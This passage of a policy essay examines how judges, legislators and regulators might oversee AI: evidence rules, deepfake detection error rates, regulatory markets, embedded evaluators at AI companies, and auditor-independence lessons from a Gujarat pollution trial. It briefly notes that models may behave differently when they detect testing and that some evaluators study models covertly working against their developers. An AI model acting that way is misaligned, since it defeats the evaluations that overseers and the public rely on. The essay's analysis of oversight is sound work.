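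Bellin would instead extend the ban on hearsay to what an AI system "told" a witness. Hearsay law generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else said, with exceptions for kinds of statement that courts consider reliable. The committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach has the advantage that every judge already knows hearsay law. However, many of the exceptions rest on human motives that a chatbot lacks, such as a patient's good reason to tell a doctor the truth.

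### Deepfakes and error rates

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. A party who calls a video fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that it is. The other side would then have to show that the video is more likely genuine than not, a higher standard than courts now apply to recordings.

The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because few judges have needed it. When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed all federal trial judges, 931 replied, and only 15 had handled a challenge to evidence as a deepfake. One committee member thought a rule premature and noted that offering fake evidence is a crime. The committee's reporter, who drafts its rules, answered that cases had begun to appear. A New York appeals court had excluded a video as a deepfake, and a federal court in Virginia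 had accepted a witness's word that a video was authentic despite a credible challenge.

Disputes over whether a video is fake will test whether judges understand error rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. If 20 of every 1,000 videos are fake, it flags 18 fakes and 49 genuine videos, so a flagged video is 73% likely to be genuine. If half the videos are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 25 genuine videos, so a flagged video is 95% likely to be fake. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, so a judge who hears only that it is "90% accurate" can't tell how likely a flagged video is to be fake, and has to ask how common fakes are among videos like the one in dispute.

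### Guidance and training for judges

Many courts outside the United States have issued guidance on how judges may use AI. In England and Wales, guidance first issued in 2023 holds judges personally responsible for material issued in their name and advises against using chatbots for legal research. New South Wales, Australia, bars judges from using generative AI to write the reasons for a judgment or to analyse evidence. Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered national guidelines in 2024, after reviewing a case in which a judge had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs.

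Rules on AI as evidence are rarer. Ontario's are among the most advanced, with draft civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes whose full text was due in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

Training in courts lags behind the use of AI. In a UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other court professionals in 96 countries, published in 2024, 44% had used AI tools at work, but only 9% said their organisations had issued guidance or provided training. Some courts are now setting up bodies to arrange training. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a permanent committee on AI that will recommend training and oversight. Ten of its 18 members are current or retired judges, and the announcement describes none of them as a computer scientist.

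Judges mostly ask for training in using AI. The 13 early adopters wanted to learn to write better prompts and spot invented citations. Both skills would have helped in Neals's and Wingate's chambers, though neither would help a judge assess a developer's safety tests.

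## Outside evaluators, auditors and AI tools

Judges, legislators and officials who can't assess a developer's safety tests could rely on experts outside government who can. If that worked well, an institution would need neither younger members nor many specialists of its own. Several newer arrangements are meant to make these experts more independent than lobbyists.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures and agencies can't turn their goals into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Governments have mostly left that job to industry standards bodies, which make political choices, such as what counts as a biased system, without answering to voters. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate.

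1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be measurable, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or general principles.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. It requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Each company chooses its regulator and can switch.
4. It audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

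A government that wants to keep advanced models from helping anyone make biological weapons could have a panel of experts license firms to test the models. The panel would license firms whose testing gives "high confidence" that a model can't be misused this way, and would decide what that phrase means as the science develops.

Hadfield and Clark want the private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since every licence requires the same outcome. This depends on the government noticing when a regulator is lax. If it doesn't, companies will favour whichever regulator is least strict. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and give two examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had too little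 money to oversee Boeing properly.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewarding AI developers that follow the rules of licensed private bodies by protecting them from some lawsuits. A government commission would license these bodies and re-audit them periodically, and a body could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke its rules. This may be easier to pass than a compulsory scheme, but it would weaken the courts as a check on any body that set its standards too low.

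Both versions could help countries that can't hire many specialists. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a poorer country could license regulators that richer countries have already vetted, while keeping the right to reverse that decision.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let in outside evaluators by agreement. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. An embedded evaluator has closer access, working inside the company, watching models during training and talking to staff.

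On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The company supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions.

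Those redactions mattered a great deal in a report METR published three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

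Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave an official who reads the report with little means of checking its conclusion. A government specialist with the right to see the evidence in confidence could check it without publishing anything. Redactions made much less difference in a pilot earlier in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

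In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each reviewer and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the agreement does not provide for any government to receive a copy.

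Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement containing these terms. Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, welcomes the programme but points out that it provides less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. He thinks Goodfire's role in the programme, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models, looks a lot like contract work.

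| Evaluator | Who chose it | Who pays | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR took no payment for its November report; Anthropic gave it free use of its models | Non-public information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

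The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. It is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture therefore depends on Anthropic for a fee and for a product it has built into its business. Anthropic said in the same announcement that funding should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share, about $200 million a year, would be 20 times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

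METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees, but they still need the company to give them access. If an evaluator publishes a damaging report, the company could invite someone else next time. None of these agreements has run long enough to show whether this risk makes evaluators more cautious.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors' honesty comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid the auditor directly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

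They randomly assigned 473 plants to keep the existing system or move to a new one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated about a fifth of the readings, without telling the auditors which ones they would check.
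- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests deliberate misreporting more than poor measurement. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Plants in the new system also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors.

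The auditors already knew how to measure smoke, so the regulator got better information without anyone learning more or joining its staff. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at nearly the same time, so the trial can't show whether random assignment would have been enough without the repeat measurements.

The Gujarat result is harder to reproduce with AI audits. Competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, so a repeat measurement can expose a lie, but competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is safe. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports for NPR that there are many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

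Random assignment would also achieve less with so few companies and evaluators. If five developers shared four evaluators, each evaluator would have a one in four chance of drawing any given developer each year, and would know it would probably evaluate all of them before long. Rotation would sacrifice some expertise too, since an evaluator learns a company's systems over time. A common pool for fees looks easier to copy. Legislators could charge each large developer a levy and pay the evaluators from it without knowing how the tests work.

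Illinois will be the first American state to make audits compulsory. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike under the voluntary agreements, a developer can't end the audits when it dislikes a finding. But unless Illinois assigns the auditors and collects their fees itself, developers will presumably choose and pay their own, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. The law's value will also depend on how much of each audit the state can see in full. The state could still decide, before the audits begin in 2028, to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests.

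### AI models as advisers

Officials can also consult AI models. A House member whose office can't afford a specialist can have a model explain a safety report within minutes, ask follow-up questions until it makes sense, and get a list of questions that a sceptical engineer would put to the company. This might help legislators more than judges, who have to be careful about taking advice that the parties never see.

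Studies of AI in government have mostly measured time saved. In Britain's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's own evaluation that year found no evidence that the assistant had raised productivity. Staff using it summarised reports faster and better, but they analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and made more mistakes. Understanding a developer's test results is more like analysing spreadsheet data than summarising reports, though models have improved a great deal since those trials.

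The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT came closer to measuring judgment, but neither it nor the British trials measured competence in AI governance. No published study seems to have tested whether AI help lets an official without technical training find the flaws in a safety evaluation.

Such a study would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give congressional aides a developer's safety report with several planted errors and let a random half use an AI model. By the earlier rule of thumb, 64 aides in each group would be enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. Both groups could then review a second report a month later without AI, to test whether the aides who had used the model had learned anything from it. Either result would be useful, because an office that always has access to the model may not need its aides to remember what it told them.

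AI advisers also raise a problem of independence, because the companies that build the best models are the ones governments want to regulate. An official might ask a company's model whether that company's safety tests are adequate. Even if no one has tampered with the model, its training could have left it with the developer's assumptions about what a good test looks like. Using models from several developers would help, although they may share the same gaps. If many offices rely on one model, they could also make the same mistake at once, whereas human aides tend to make different ones.

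### Why governments still need some experts

Officials who rely on outside evaluators or AI models still have to judge advice they could not have produced themselves. An official who doesn't know what a good evaluation looks like can't tell a careful evaluator from a careless one, or notice that an AI model has answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that under their own proposal for regulatory markets, governments would still need more in-house expertise, and that the markets would reduce but not eliminate the problem of recruiting it.

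Hadfield and Clark reply that a government would need fewer experts, because it would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This argument is persuasive for software that screens job applicants, which many firms make or use, but weaker for the most advanced models, which only a few companies can build. They concede that a market of regulators would struggle with only two or three customers, so their proposal would save governments the least work on the models that raise the hardest technical questions.

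Checking a sample still takes less work than checking everything. If inspectors repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, an evaluator who falsifies k results has a chance of

1 − 0.8ᵏ

that inspectors will repeat at least one of them. That is 20% for one false result, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Repeating tests catches lies and sloppy work, but not a test that was badly designed in the first place, which takes an expert who can think of a better one.

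If a full evaluation of an advanced model took one specialist 12 months and developers released ten such models a year, a government would need ten specialists to do all the work itself. It would need only two to repeat a fifth of the work, but two people are unlikely to know enough about biology, cyberattacks, deception in models and the statistics of testing. Hiring one expert in each subject would bring the number to four, still fewer than half of the ten.

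Those few would have to be good enough to get a job at METR if their agency is to find the weakness in METR's work. Kevin Kosar's view that Congress only needs people who know far more than the average legislator may be right for an aide who helps a member choose between two expert reports, but an agency doing this kind of checking needs more expertise than that.

AI companies compete for outside experts too. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. A government that relied entirely on a few such organisations could lose its best adviser to an acquisition.

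Turnover also does more harm to a small in-house team. A department of 100 specialists can absorb two departures, but if two people left a team of four with one expert per subject, the government could no longer check half of what its evaluators tell it.
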